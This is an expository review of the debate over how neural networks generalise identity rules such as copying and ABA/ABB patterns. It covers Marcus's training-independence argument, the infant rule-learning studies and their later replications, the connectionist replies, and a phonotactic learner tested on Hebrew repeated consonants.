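# Weight sharing, copying and identity markers: built-in structure that helps neural networks generalise abstract relations

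## Rules about sameness and why plain networks missed them, 1998–1999

An identity rule depends only on whether elements are the same, not on which elements they are. Suppose that in a toy language of two-letter words, AA and BB are words but AB is not. Someone who has learned this and then sees the letters Y and Z for the first time will normally accept YY and reject YZ, although none of the examples contained Y or Z. They apply a relation between the two positions, that the second letter repeats the first, to the new letters. Other identity rules include "the third item repeats the first", which psychologists write as ABA, and the instruction to copy any input.

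Human languages often use rules about sameness. Indonesian makes the plural of *buku* (book) by repeating it, *buku-buku*. Hebrew has a rule against identical neighbouring consonants in the root of a word, and its speakers extend that rule to roots they have never heard. The psychologist Gary Marcus gives both examples in *Relations between Variables* (2001), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*. In the late 1990s he had argued that the neural networks then most popular in psychology could not learn identity rules in the way people do, and he traced this to a specific property of how such networks learn.

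### Units, weights and codes

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, each of which has a weight. Each unit holds a number called its activity. Input units take their activities from the data, output units give the answer, and there may be one or more layers of hidden units in between. A hidden or output unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. At the time this was usually the logistic curve, which converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. The weights start out as small random numbers. In gradient learning, the network is given an example, its output is compared with the right answer (the target), and every weight is changed slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When there are hidden layers, the standard way to calculate these changes is back-propagation, which starts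 from the error at the output and works backwards.

Symbols have to enter a network as numbers, and the choice of code matters. A one-hot code represents each symbol as a vector with a single 1, in a position reserved for that symbol. The toy language needs 26 units for the first letter and 26 for the second, and the word AA switches on one unit in each bank. Under this code, A and Y share no active units. In a distributed code, a symbol is a pattern over several units that stand for features, so different symbols can overlap. For instance, the sounds *b* and *d* are both voiced (the vocal cords vibrate), so a code based on speech features would give them a shared "voiced" unit. Below, "feature overlap" means that training and test items share active input units.

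With a one-hot code, the units for Y and Z stay at 0 while the network trains on AA, BB and AB, so training doesn't change the weights from those units. The scores for YY and YZ differ only through two of these weights, one from the second-position Y unit and one from the second-position Z unit, so which word scores higher is a matter of chance.

Logic alone does not determine which generalisation is right. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives the pairs (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 6) and (8, 8) and asks what goes with 7. Nearly everyone would say 7, though the rule "keep even numbers, subtract one from odd ones" fits the four pairs just as well and gives 6. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well. Every learner has an inductive bias, so the interesting question about a network is whether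 its bias resembles the human one.

### Copying even numbers

Marcus built his best-known test from that example. The task is to copy a five-digit binary number. The training cases are the fifteen even numbers from 00010 to 11110, so the last digit is always 0. The test case is 11111. The adults Marcus asked consistently answered 11111, which will surprise few readers, but the evidence is weak because he describes the testing as informal and reports no figures.

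For the simulations he used a ten-digit version, with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. When he trained the network on all 1,024 possible strings, it easily learned to copy them. When he trained it only on the even numbers, it failed to copy odd ones. Given ten ones, for example, it returned nine ones followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not fix this.

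Marcus describes the difference between the two conditions using a *training space*. Suppose every input is a list of features, each either 0 or 1. A new item lies inside the training space if each of its features had the same value in at least one training item, even if the combination is new. After training on 101 and 011, the item 111 is inside. The item 110 is outside, because no training item had a 0 in third place. In binary, all odd numbers lie outside the training space of the even numbers, because they end in 1 and even numbers end in 0.

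This task represents each number as a pattern over several units, not as a one-hot code. 11111 shares four of its five active units with 11110, but they differ at the last digit, which is the one that matters. Marcus stresses that the network's answer is also a defensible inference, because the last digit is never 1 in the training data.

### Why the last digit never learns

Marcus's explanation, which he named *training independence*, follows from the learning equations. For a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*, back-propagation changes the weight by

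change in weight = learning rate × error signal of *j* × activity of *a*,

where, for logistic output units,

error signal of *j* = (target − output) × output × (1 − output).

In a simple network, five input units connect directly to five output units, the learning rate is 0.5, and all weights start so close to zero that every output is near 0.5. The training item is 00110. The fourth output should be 1, so its error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The weight from the fourth input to the fourth output therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.125 × 1 = 0.0625, a small step towards copying. The weight from the fifth input to the fourth output changes by 0.5 × 0.125 × 0 = 0. Every other weight from the fifth input also stays unchanged, on this item and on every other even number. A weight that starts at 0.03 will still be 0.03 after a million such examples. Hidden layers do not help, because the weight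 from an input unit to a hidden unit also changes in proportion to the input unit's activity.

Training also teaches the network to keep its fifth output off. That output's target is 0 on every training item, so its error signal is always negative (−0.125 at the start), and each update lowers the weights that reach it from active inputs and never raises them. Suppose that after long training the weights from the first four inputs to the fifth output have fallen to −2 each, while the weight from the fifth input is still at its initial 0.03. If the network is then given 11111, the fifth output receives −8 + 0.03 = −7.97, which the logistic curve turns into about 0.0003.

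The fourth output unit has learned to follow the fourth input, but nothing in the equations lets the fifth output unit benefit from that learning. The error signal for each output unit contains that unit's own target and activity, but no term for the targets of other output units. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus considers the objection that output units influence one another through the hidden units they share. He accepts that they do, but argues that this influence is not enough because, however helpful the hidden layer becomes, each output unit must still learn its own connections from that layer separately.

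If an input unit is stuck during training at a value other than 0, the weight change is no longer zero. Marcus says that the mathematics is more complicated in that case, and that he relies on simulations, in which the network appears to learn nothing useful about such a unit.

### More data, and data of other kinds

The same difficulty appears with sequences of words. The simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. Its memory is a copy of its hidden activities from the previous step. Marcus trained one with 13 input units, 13 output units and 40 hidden units on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", and then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket", but the network did not activate the blicket unit. Depending on its random starting weights, it activated "rose"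 or "tulip" in some runs and no unit strongly in others.

Marcus argues that the networks did not fail merely because they lacked people's lifetime of experience. More examples of the same kind would not help. A network could train on "an X is an X" with 999 words and still fail on the thousandth, because that word's output unit would have had no training on the pattern. Experience of another kind did not help in his simulations either. He first trained the ten-digit network to copy all numbers, including odd ones, so that the last digit was familiar. He then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers, and it did not reverse odd numbers correctly. A person who sees WXH become HXW, and HKX become XKH, has no trouble turning SOC into COS.

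That second answer is weaker because it rests on results from a few particular kinds of prior training, whereas the first follows from the equations. Larger and more varied prior training might have a different effect.

Such networks can still generalise in some ways. Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on sentences in which John and Bill each loved Mary and Susan. Given the new fragment "John blickets", it activated the units for Susan and Mary to about 0.70, which was a reasonable prediction. But when he then trained it on "John blickets Susan", the activation for Mary fell. The two units had behaved alike because they had been trained alike, and they diverged once their training differed. A network of this kind can sort a new item into a category it already has, but copying a new item requires an output the network has never had to produce.

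### One unit or many

*Relations between Variables* centres its argument on this last point. Marcus focuses on functions that apply to every item in their domain and give each item a different output, which he calls "universally quantified one-to-one mappings". Copying is the simplest, and adding *-ing* to a verb is another. Deciding whether a number is odd is not one, since many inputs share an answer. He chose these mappings because a system can't reproduce them by memorising examples or sorting items into categories.

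Networks can represent such functions, and some always do. For example, one input unit can hold a whole number as its activity and connect to one output unit with a weight of 1.0 and no squashing curve. This network copies 7, 3,252 or any other number, and a few examples are enough to set its single weight. With a weight of 2.0, it doubles the number. But it can do almost nothing else, and it could never learn to map a person's place in the phone book to a telephone number.

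When many units together encode one item, as with the digits, the network is far more flexible. It can represent copying, with a strong weight from each input to its partner and zeros elsewhere, as well as arbitrary tables of inputs and outputs. Back-propagation doesn't favour copying over the other possibilities, so the network learns to copy a given digit only if the training data illustrate copying for that digit. This is also why Marcus sets aside the well-known proofs that some network can approximate any function, since they concern what networks can represent and his complaint was about what they learn from limited data.

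Marcus doubted that a better distributed code, in which every new word consists of familiar features, would solve the problem in general. Some new items will have new features, and overlapping codes become ambiguous when a network has to give several answers at once. In his example, the code for Arthur is units 1 and 2, for Victoria 3 and 4, for Penny 1 and 3, and for Mike 2 and 4. When asked for Penny's children, the network should activate Arthur and Victoria, but this turns on all four units, as would Penny and Mike. Marcus adds that where a carefully chosen code does work, the success is due to the code and not the network.

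### Seven-month-old infants

The argument depends on some learners generalising outside their training space, and the most famous evidence that they do came from babies. *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999) reports three experiments with 16 infants each. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and listened for two minutes (three for the first six infants) to synthetic three-syllable "sentences". One group heard an ABA pattern, such as *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, and the other heard ABB, such as *ga ti ti*. There were 16 sentences, each played three times.

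The test sentences used only new syllables, with *wo fe wo* and *de ko de* following the ABA pattern and *wo fe fe* and *de ko ko* following ABB. A light flashed on one side, and when the infant turned to it, a loudspeaker behind the light repeated one sentence until the infant had looked away for two seconds or until 15 seconds had passed. Infants often attend longer to unfamiliar things, so longer looking during sentences with the pattern they had not heard in training would suggest that they had learned the training pattern itself.

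In the first experiment, some sequences of speech features, such as voiced–unvoiced–voiced, occurred in both the training items and the matching test items, so infants might have learned those sequences. The second experiment used new syllables to remove that cue. The third contrasted AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart merely by noticing one.

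| Experiment | Patterns | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA, ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| 2 | ABA, ABB, features controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | AAB, ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, and anything near 1 is very large for work with infants.

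Marcus and colleagues also ran simple recurrent networks on the task, but these could not tell the two kinds of test sentence apart. They attribute this to training independence, meaning that the network adjusts the weights for each word separately, so nothing it learns passes to new words. They note that a network whose input units stood for speech features might manage the first experiment, though not the other two. Alhama and Zuidema (2018), in *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, later repeated the simulation with a feature code and 160 settings of the network for each pattern. On the original test items, none of the settings for ABA and about 2% of those for ABB gave significantly better predictions for the familiar pattern. With a larger set of test items, the figures rose to about 2% for ABA and 39% for ABB. Alhama and Zuidema suspect that immediate repetitions, as in ABB, are easier.

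The 1999 paper's claims about networks have therefore held up reasonably well, but its infant findings have not. A 2019 meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues put the average effect across 91 studies at 0.25, far below the original values, with very large differences between studies. It also found signs of publication bias, meaning that failed attempts had probably gone unpublished. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) then repeated the second experiment as closely as possible in four Dutch laboratories, using the original sound files. The 96 infants looked for 6.52 seconds at the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds at the other. A Bayesian analysis, which can separate evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence, favoured no effect by about three to one.

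The largest test, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), pooled data from 30 laboratories, which tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months old. The 650 infants left after exclusions showed no significant preference, and the Bayesian evidence for no effect was strong. Age, the number of languages at home and the method of testing made no difference. Of 31 samples, 30 gave no evidence of rule learning. A preprint on 86 of these infants, *Brief Report: Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?*, reports a second session six months after the first, and its Bayesian analyses gave no evidence of rule learning.

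It is hard to go on believing the original claim that a short exposure produces a large and nearly universal effect at seven months. *ManyBabies 3* was not an exact repeat, though, since it used new syllables and several testing methods. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that synthetic English syllables may have been so novel to Dutch infants that two minutes were too short for them to get past the sounds and learn the structure. An infant might also learn a pattern and then show no preference either way.

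The case against the networks does not depend on the babies, however. It requires only that some learners extend identity rules to new symbols, and adults do this when they turn SOC into COS. Without the evidence from babies, we lose the most striking reason to think the ability is innate, which was the suggestion that babies have it in their first year and can use it after two minutes of listening.

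### What Marcus claimed

Marcus's 1998 conclusion covers feedforward and simple recurrent networks and, more generally, any model that trains each connection weight independently. He argued that such models cannot learn to extend functions like copying outside the training space. Later discussion has often turned this into the claim that neural networks cannot learn rules, which Marcus did not say. A note in the infant paper states that the problem is "not with neural networks per se" and points to less common designs that do represent variables. A variable is a placeholder, such as the *x* in "output *x*". An operation over variables, such as copying one item or comparing two, treats whatever fills the placeholder in the same way, whether it is familiar or not.

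Marcus also argues, more contestably, that a network which did succeed would probably implement operations over variables, and so would not be an alternative to them. He discusses a tiny network with one input and one output unit that slides along the string and copies one digit at a time. He agrees that it would copy any number, but calls it "patently symbolic" because it does exactly what a short program with a "copy bit X" instruction does. Others could describe the same device as an ordinary network that uses one weight at every position. The mathematics of training independence is consistent with both descriptions. It shows only that learning one weight does not help set another that is learned separately, so a designer can use it to identify fairly precisely what to change.

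The first critics mostly changed the input code or gave the network earlier experience, but the more lasting repairs build something in, and there are three kinds. Some designers mark repeats in the input with a special code that means "same as before" whatever the symbol is, so that even a new symbol has a familiar feature. Others add a copying mechanism that lets an input element reach the output unchanged. Others share weights, using the same trainable numbers at several places so that what the network learns at one digit or word applies at all of them. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, used shared weights to get a convolutional network to copy the odd numbers.

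## First replies: shared features and prior experience, 1999–2018

Marcus's first critics did not dispute his account of how networks learn. In *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?*, McClelland and Plaut (1999), two psychologists who had long looked for alternatives to rules, agree that a new item can benefit from earlier learning only by activating some of the same units. Marcus replied that he had made almost exactly this point himself.

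McClelland and Plaut argued that the overlap need not be in the input, because it can arise in the hidden layers, whose codes the network learns. By seven months an infant has heard a great deal of speech from which to learn such codes, so even a syllable that is new in the experiment, such as *wo*, may be coded in a way the infant has already learned.

### Features that happen to match

A code made of speech features shows how overlap between syllables could help a network generalise. In a code for voicing alone, one unit is 1 for a voiced consonant and 0 for an unvoiced one. The ABA training items in the first infant experiment included *ga ti ga*, which is 1, 0, 1 in this code, and *ta la ta*, which is 0, 1, 0. A network could receive the voicing of the first two syllables and predict the voicing of the third. It would get every training item right with a weight of 4 from the first syllable's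 unit, a weight of 0 from the second's and a constant input of −2.

When the network is given *wo fe*, which was not in its training data, the output unit receives 4 − 2 = 2. The logistic function turns this into 0.88, so the network predicts a voiced syllable, which matches *wo* but not *fe*. After ABB training, the weight of 4 would be on the second syllable instead. The output unit would then receive −2 and the prediction would be 0.12, which fits *fe* better.

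So the network has generalised only the voicing from *ga ti ga* to *wo fe wo*. It would accept *wo fe de* just as readily, because *d* is voiced too. To copy the whole syllable, it would need a trained connection for every feature of a syllable, and each feature would have to vary in the training data.

Marcus and colleagues designed their second experiment so that this could not happen. The training syllables, as in *le di le* and *wi je wi*, all have voiced consonants. The test items are *ba po ba* and *ko ga ko* (or *ba po po* and *ko ga ga*), whose two consonants differ in voicing. Because the voicing unit is always 1 in training, the network learns to predict a voiced syllable. It therefore predicts *ba* after *ba po*, which is right for ABA, but *ga* after *ko ga*, which is wrong. A network trained on ABB would make the same two predictions, so voicing no longer distinguishes the patterns.

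McClelland and Plaut doubted that the experimenters had thought of every feature an infant might use. In their example, if AAB sentences tended to run loud–loud–soft both in training and at test, an infant could learn the loudness pattern and ignore the syllables. This could happen even if the training and test syllables differed in overall loudness, provided that infants code each syllable relative to its neighbours.

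In his reply, *Connectionism: with or without rules?* (1999), Marcus reports that the relevant differences in loudness were below one decibel, probably too small to hear. He also tested six more infants on sentences whose second word differed noticeably from the others in loudness and pitch, and five of them still looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. That follow-up is weak evidence now, because six infants are very few and Visser and colleagues found no such preference in hundreds. The decibel measurement is the better answer, though it rules out only one candidate feature.

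McClelland and Plaut also suggested that infants may simply perceive whether a syllable repeats one they have just heard. Experiments that measure looking time already assume that infants notice repetition. Infants would then hear an AAB sentence as "same, different" and an ABB sentence as "different, same", whatever the syllables, and could tell them apart by ordinary statistical learning. Marcus accepted that this would work but objected that "relocating a rule is not tantamount to eliminating it", because he considered a device that can compare any two syllables to be a rule already.

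By this stage the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both could agree that the task is easy for a learner that receives "same" and "different" as inputs. They differed over whether to call the source of those inputs perception or a rule, and neither could explain how an infant comes to have it. McClelland and Plaut thought it might be learned. Marcus objected that nobody had shown how, and that learning could never start unless some learning mechanism was innate.

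### Teaching a network what "same" means

*Relations between Variables* counts at least nine models of the infant results that appeared in under a year. In *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, Alhama and Zuidema (2019) compare one symbolic model and eleven neural networks, including Marcus's failed network.

In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, Seidenberg and Elman (1999) defend a model that learns about sameness before it is trained on the task. The model is a simple recurrent network that represents each syllable with twelve phonetic features. In the first phase, the network received 120 different syllables, and a single output unit learned to signal whether the current syllable was the same as the one before. They kept the resulting weights and trained a second output unit to give 0 for ABA sentences and 1 for ABB sentences. On the test sentences, this unit gave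 0.004 for *ba po ba* and 0.008 for *ko ga ko*, compared with 0.853 for *ba po po* and 0.622 for *ko ga ga*.

Marcus replied that even if the network contains no rule, its external teacher does, and the teacher is part of the system. During training, the teacher must be able to compare the two syllables in any pair and supply the right answer. Seidenberg and Elman answered that feedback does not turn a network into a rule-follower: "the bit is not a variable and the network is not a rule". In their view, what matters is how the network performs the task.

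Marcus's point holds as an objection to a theory of how infants learn. In a prediction task, the target is the next syllable, which the infant hears anyway. But nobody tells an infant "same" or "different", and the infants did not hear labelled examples of both patterns, whereas this network was trained on them. Seidenberg and Elman say they were showing only that the information would be enough if babies had it, not explaining exactly how babies acquire it.

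But the rule in the teacher may not be why the network succeeds. In Marcus's own copying task, the targets also come from a rule that holds for every number, "output the input", and the network still failed. The network receives a teacher's rule only as a finite list of right answers, and what it does with other items after training depends on its weights and the input code. Alhama and Zuidema take a similar view in their review, where they say that a training signal that can be written as a rule does not make the network carry out symbolic operations. Whether this network had learned sameness in general is a separate question, which four test sentences, one of them scoring 0.622, are too few to answer.

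Shastri and Chang's model of the same year also trains on information about repeats, but they agreed with Marcus and meant it to show how neurons could implement a rule. One group of units represents the phonetic features of the current syllable, and three more represent first, second and third position. The model links a syllable to a position by making their units fire at the same moment. For *le di le*, the training target turns on both the first and third position units each time *le* sounds, and the second when *di* does. A hidden unit linked to both the first and third positions then comes to represent ABA, and any new syllable can take those positions.

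Marcus accepted that Shastri and Chang's model uses variables, though they exist in time instead of in separate places. The review is more critical, because the target again reveals which positions match and the design is tied to three-syllable sentences. Marcus's complaint about Seidenberg and Elman's training signal also applies to Shastri and Chang's. Unlike Seidenberg and Elman's model, however, theirs also has units for positions, independent of what fills them, so its generality does not depend on the training signal alone.

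In 2000, Dominey and Ramus ran a cleaner test of what a built-in comparison adds, using one design with and without it. The full version stored recent items in something like registers, which are memory slots that can hold any item, and compared their contents with the current input. It reproduced the infant results, while the version without these parts did not. *Relations between Variables* emphasises this result, with some reason, since most of the other models differ from one another in several ways at once.

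### Graded codes

Negishi changed only the input, replacing Marcus's on-or-off units with two graded values for each syllable, one for the height of the vowel and one for where in the mouth the consonant is made. The simple recurrent network then made larger errors on sentences with the unfamiliar pattern, consistent with the infants looking longer when they heard such sentences.

Training independence explains why this could help. A graded unit is seldom at 0, so nearly all syllables train the same weight, and a new syllable uses that weight too. In effect, the code shares one weight among all the values on a scale. Marcus replied that such a unit *is* a variable, like the single unit in his own example that copies any number. Alhama and Zuidema are not persuaded, because the value in Negishi's network must pass through the hidden units' nonlinear response and mix with the network's memory,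 so the network cannot copy it directly.

Both sides drew conclusions too quickly about a related model by Shultz. It uses one input unit for each position in the sentence and gives each syllable an arbitrary number, such as 1 for *ga*, 3 for *li* and 7 for *ni*. The network has to reproduce its input, and it made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus again interpreted this as a copying rule. Vilcu and Hadley later examined the network and found that it did not copy in this way. It also failed to separate ABA from ABB when tested with other syllables, and it did not generalise to numbers outside the range of the code. It had matched the infant data without an identity rule, either learned or built in.

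### Mapping new words onto old ones

Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, let the network keep learning during the test. They added an encoding layer between the input and hidden units of a simple recurrent network and gave the test syllables their own input units. The network first learned to predict the training sentences. At test, they froze the weights from the encoding layer to the hidden units. Those weights held what the network had learned about order. Other weights could still change, including those from the new syllables' input units.

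If the network has learned *ga ti ga* and is then given *wo fe wo*, it can reduce its errors by giving *wo* the internal code that *ga* had and *fe* the code that *ti* had, so that its earlier learning applies. The sentence *wo fe fe* fits the frozen part of the network less well. Learning thus creates the kind of overlap McClelland and Plaut had in mind, which is absent from the input. Altmann and Dienes trained eight networks on each pattern and presented every test sentence to each network ten times. The predictions were significantly closer to the actual syllables when the sentence followed the familiar pattern.

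Marcus conceded that he had misdescribed an earlier version of this model, but he had three complaints about the new one. If the most active output unit counts as the network's answer, as was usual, the answer swings back and forth between the two patterns. The network also needs to repeat each sentence, and it needs an outside mechanism that knows which weights to freeze. His most serious complaint is that the network learns a translation between two vocabularies rather than a rule. He let the model adapt to *wo fe wo* and then compared *fe wo fe* with *fe wo wo*. The first is also ABA, but the model favoured the second, apparently because it had learned that *wo* comes third.

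Marcus and Bandi Rao reported that infants did the opposite and treated *fe wo fe* as the familiar kind. Given the later record of such experiments, the simulation is a safer basis for the argument. The network could not recognise the ABA pattern after its two syllables were swapped, which anyone who had understood the pattern could do.

The psychologist Steven Phillips had already encountered the difficulty of matching new symbols to old knowledge. Phillips (1998), in *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans*, used a task with four states, arranged like the corners of a square, and two operations, a horizontal move and a vertical move. Each version of the task labels the corners with arbitrary letter strings and the moves with arbitrary shapes. Given a string and a shape, one has to name the string at the corner where the move ends. Nobody can know the first two of the eight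 answers in a new version, but by their fourth version people got the other six right.

Phillips's network had separate input and output units for each version of the task, joined through hidden layers that all versions used. He chose one-hot codes to make sure that no accidental similarity between symbols could help. The network learned the first version, and this gave it no advantage at all on the next. Too many settings of the weights fitted the new training examples without giving the right answers to the remaining questions. Phillips then worked out the most that certain additions could achieve, each building on the ones before:

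| Design | Most answers it could predict in a new version |
|---|---|
| Shared hidden layers only | 0 |
| As few internal states as the task allows | 4 |
| The same connections for reading a symbol and for producing it | 5 |
| Weight changes that give each symbol exactly one corner | 6 |
| People | 6 |

The step from five to six is the most instructive. Two examples can show which corners three of the strings belong to. A person then infers that the fourth string belongs to the remaining corner. Training independence prevents an ordinary network from making this inference, because the fourth string has not appeared yet. Phillips's remedy is to make the weights compete. Strengthening some connections then weakens others, which links the unused string to the unused corner.

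Phillips summarises the first row by saying that weight sharing in itself gives no transfer. That is true of his network, but weight sharing can mean different things. Here the versions share the middle of the network, while each symbol still enters and leaves through its own weights, to which training independence fully applies. Mitchell and Bowers later shared the weights that read the symbols, and their networks generalised without any overlap in features. Sharing the middle did not always fail, either. Phillips cites a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned two family trees of the same shape. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another, but its training had already covered nearly everything else about both families.

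### Memory slots and a steady supply of new syllables

Much of the exchange was about how to score a model. In *Transfer of learning* (1999), Christiansen and Curtin described a network that learned to divide speech into words. They argued that it found the words more easily in sentences with an unfamiliar pattern (80%) than in those with a familiar one (75%), which might make the unfamiliar sentences more noticeable to infants. Marcus pointed out that nobody had shown the difference to be reliable. Christiansen and Curtin also showed that the network's hidden units separated the two kinds of sentence, but with 80 hidden units and only four different test sentences, some way of separating them was almost certain to exist.

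When Alhama and Zuidema returned to the problem in 2018, they therefore added a stricter test to the usual one, which checks only whether a network does better on one pattern than on the other. They took the network's prediction for the third syllable, found the syllable whose code was nearest, and checked whether it was the right one. The results showed that a network can tell ABA from ABB quite reliably while seldom predicting the syllable that the rule requires.

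They started with an echo state network. Its hidden units have fixed random connections that retain traces of earlier inputs for a while, and training changes only the output weights. They tried 200 settings for each pattern with an enlarged set of test items. After ABB training, 60.5% of the settings gave significantly better predictions for the familiar pattern. After ABA training, only 1.5% did, and 21.5% gave better predictions for ABB.

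For *pre-wiring*, they arranged the hidden units as a delay line, a chain of layers in which each unit passes its activity to its partner in the next layer with a weight of 1. At every step a syllable moves one layer along, growing fainter but keeping the same code. Each layer therefore acts as a slot for the syllable heard a certain number of steps ago. An ordinary echo state network also retains earlier syllables, but it may scramble their codes. With the delay line, the share of settings that succeeded on ABA rose to 11.3%, while the share for ABB barely changed, at 57.5%. Under the strict test, even the best settings rarely got more than 12% of the syllables right for ABA and 20% for ABB.

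For *pre-training*, they ran the network through 100 rounds of learning, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. The first round used four syllables in the A role and four in the B role, as in the infant experiment. Before each new round, they replaced one syllable in each role. The test items never changed. Repeatedly introducing unexpected syllables was meant to move the network away from solutions that fit only the current ones.

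Accuracy was high on both patterns only when the delay line was combined with pre-training. Pre-training without the delay line left accuracy near zero for ABA and mostly around 20% for ABB, even over the last 25 rounds.

Training independence may explain this result, although Alhama and Zuidema do not put it this way. The delay line turns ABA into a copying task, because the first syllable's features are still available when the network has to predict the third. But each output unit must still learn its own connection to the matching feature of the first syllable, as in Marcus's copying task. A few syllables do not exercise all the features, but a long succession of new ones probably does. It also breaks up accidental links between features, so by the end the test syllables may contain little that the network has not practised. On this reading, the result supports McClelland and Plaut on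 the importance of overlap but does not remove the limit Marcus identified.

Alhama and Zuidema think that introducing the new syllables gradually matters, as well as how many there are. They may be right, but they report no run in which the network received all the syllables at once. They also deny that the delay line amounts to a set of variables, because the network has to learn which slot to use. Still, the designer has to make the line long enough to reach back to the repeated item.

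The study has an obvious gap as a model of infants, because its pre-training consists of long practice on the same pattern the network will face at test. In 2002 Altmann had tried more natural pre-training, using 10,000 simple English-like sentences before introducing any syllables. His network then predicted the familiar pattern better than the other, without any frozen weights. But he scored it by how closely its predictions resembled the right syllables, not by whether it picked them, and it too went over each test sentence several times. Neither study applied the strict test to a network with ordinary experience of language.

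## Marking repeated consonants in models of word sounds, 2008–2022

Linguists ran into the same problem in models of word sounds. The learner in these models gets ordinary experience of a language, or at least of its vocabulary, and adult speakers can rate the same invented words that the model scores. English speakers know the word *brick*. They accept *blick* as a possible word and reject *bnick*, although neither exists. Linguists call this knowledge phonotactics.

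Some phonotactic rules depend on whether sounds are identical, and the best-studied example comes from Hebrew. Hebrew forms verbs by adding vowels to a root, usually of three consonants. The last two consonants of a root may be identical, as in *simem* ("he intoxicated"), from s-m-m, but the first two may not, so speakers reject *sisem*.

### A grammar made of weighted bans

Hayes and Wilson (2008), in *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning*, describe a program that learns phonotactics from a list of real words. Its grammar is a set of bans, which linguists call constraints. Each ban has a weight, which is never negative. A word's score adds up its offences:

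score = weight of ban 1 × times the word breaks ban 1 + weight of ban 2 × times the word breaks ban 2 + …

A word's probability is proportional to exp(−score). The exact probability is exp(−score) divided by the sum of exp(−score) over all possible words. That sum is the same for every word, so it cancels in the ratio of two words' probabilities.

Hayes and Wilson illustrate this with two bans, one on starting with a vowel (weight 3) and one on ending with a consonant (weight 2). A word made of a consonant followed by a vowel breaks neither, so its value is exp(0) = 1. Adding a final consonant lowers the value to exp(−2), about 0.14. A word consisting of a single vowel has the value exp(−3), about 0.05.

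The program never receives examples of impossible words. It sets the weights to make the real vocabulary as probable as possible. For each ban, it compares how often real words break the ban with how often words drawn from the current grammar would. If real words break it less often, the program raises the ban's weight. The search cannot get stuck at a second-best set of weights, because the probability of the vocabulary has only one peak as the weights vary.

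The program also finds the bans itself. The designer supplies the language's sounds, their features and the format of a ban, which is a short sequence of sound classes. For the consonants that begin English words, this format allowed about 3.5 million possible bans. The program looks first for bans that real words break much less often than expected, and among those it takes short, broad ones before long, narrow ones. Its predictions for English word beginnings correlated at 0.946 with people's judgements.

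### Why the format cannot express sameness

A labial is a consonant made with the lips, such as *b*, *p* or *m*. The program can easily learn a ban on two labials in a row. The ban rules out *bb* and *mm*, but also *bm* and *mp*, because the program checks each position against its own class and never compares the two positions with each other.

No choice of classes lets a single two-place ban cover all the doubled consonants and nothing else. If a ban covers both *bb* and *mm*, then *b* and *m* each belong to both the first class and the second, so the ban must also cover *bm* and *mb*. The program therefore has to approximate "the same consonant twice" with many narrow bans, each with its own weight and evidence.

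The difficulty resembles training independence. When a model learns that *bb* is bad at the start of a root, it raises the weight of a ban stated in terms of labials. This doesn't help it reject a doubled consonant of another kind, though feature overlap may help if the new consonant belongs to the right classes.

### Foreign consonants in Hebrew

*On the Role of Variables in Phonology* (Berent, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) tested this on Hebrew. Its four authors include Colin Wilson, who had co-written the program, and Gary Marcus. They trained the program on 1,449 three-consonant roots, then used it to score invented roots that Hebrew speakers had rated in earlier experiments.

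Some of the invented roots contained only native consonants. Others repeated one of four sounds foreign to Hebrew: the *ch* of *chat*, the *j* of *jam*, the *th* of *thin*, and *w*. Speakers had extended the Hebrew rule to *ch*, *j* and *th*, rating k-th-th above th-th-k, but not to *w*. The sound *w* is a glide, and Hebrew does not allow identical glides at either the start or the end of a root.

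With native consonants, the program, like the speakers, gave worse scores to roots that began with a repeat. It did this through several bans, each covering only some consonants. One forbids a root to start with a labial followed by a labial stop such as *b*. Its weight is 1.899, so it multiplies the probability of b-b-g by exp(−1.899), or about 0.15, but it does not affect b-g-g or m-m-g. A separate ban covers k-k-t, and a third, weaker one covers r-r-l.

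For the four foreign consonants taken together, the program did not reliably separate initial from final repeats. It did better on *ch* and *j*, whose feature values all occur in Hebrew. It did not reliably distinguish the two patterns for *th*, and it scored w-w-g above g-w-w, a preference the speakers did not share.

The program's scores depended mostly on whether the sounds were foreign. Any *th* breaks its most heavily weighted ban, which has a weight of 3.274. Both th-th-k and k-th-th break this ban twice, which adds 6.548 to each score and does not help rank them. For the speakers, the penalty for repeating a foreign consonant was about half as large as the effect of the repeat's position, but for the program it was more than six times as large.

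Berent and colleagues had changed how the program searches for bans, but this did not cause the failure. The published version of the program did worse, and could not reliably tell initial repeats from final ones even with native consonants.

Wilson then added one new kind of ban, in which a variable stands for any member of a class and must have the same value in both places. This let the program represent the ban "no consonant followed by itself at the start of a root", which it learned with a weight of 1.828. That weight makes a root that begins with a repeat about six times less probable, whatever the consonant. Like the speakers, the revised program distinguished initial from final repeats for native consonants and for *ch*, *j* and *th*, but not for *w*.

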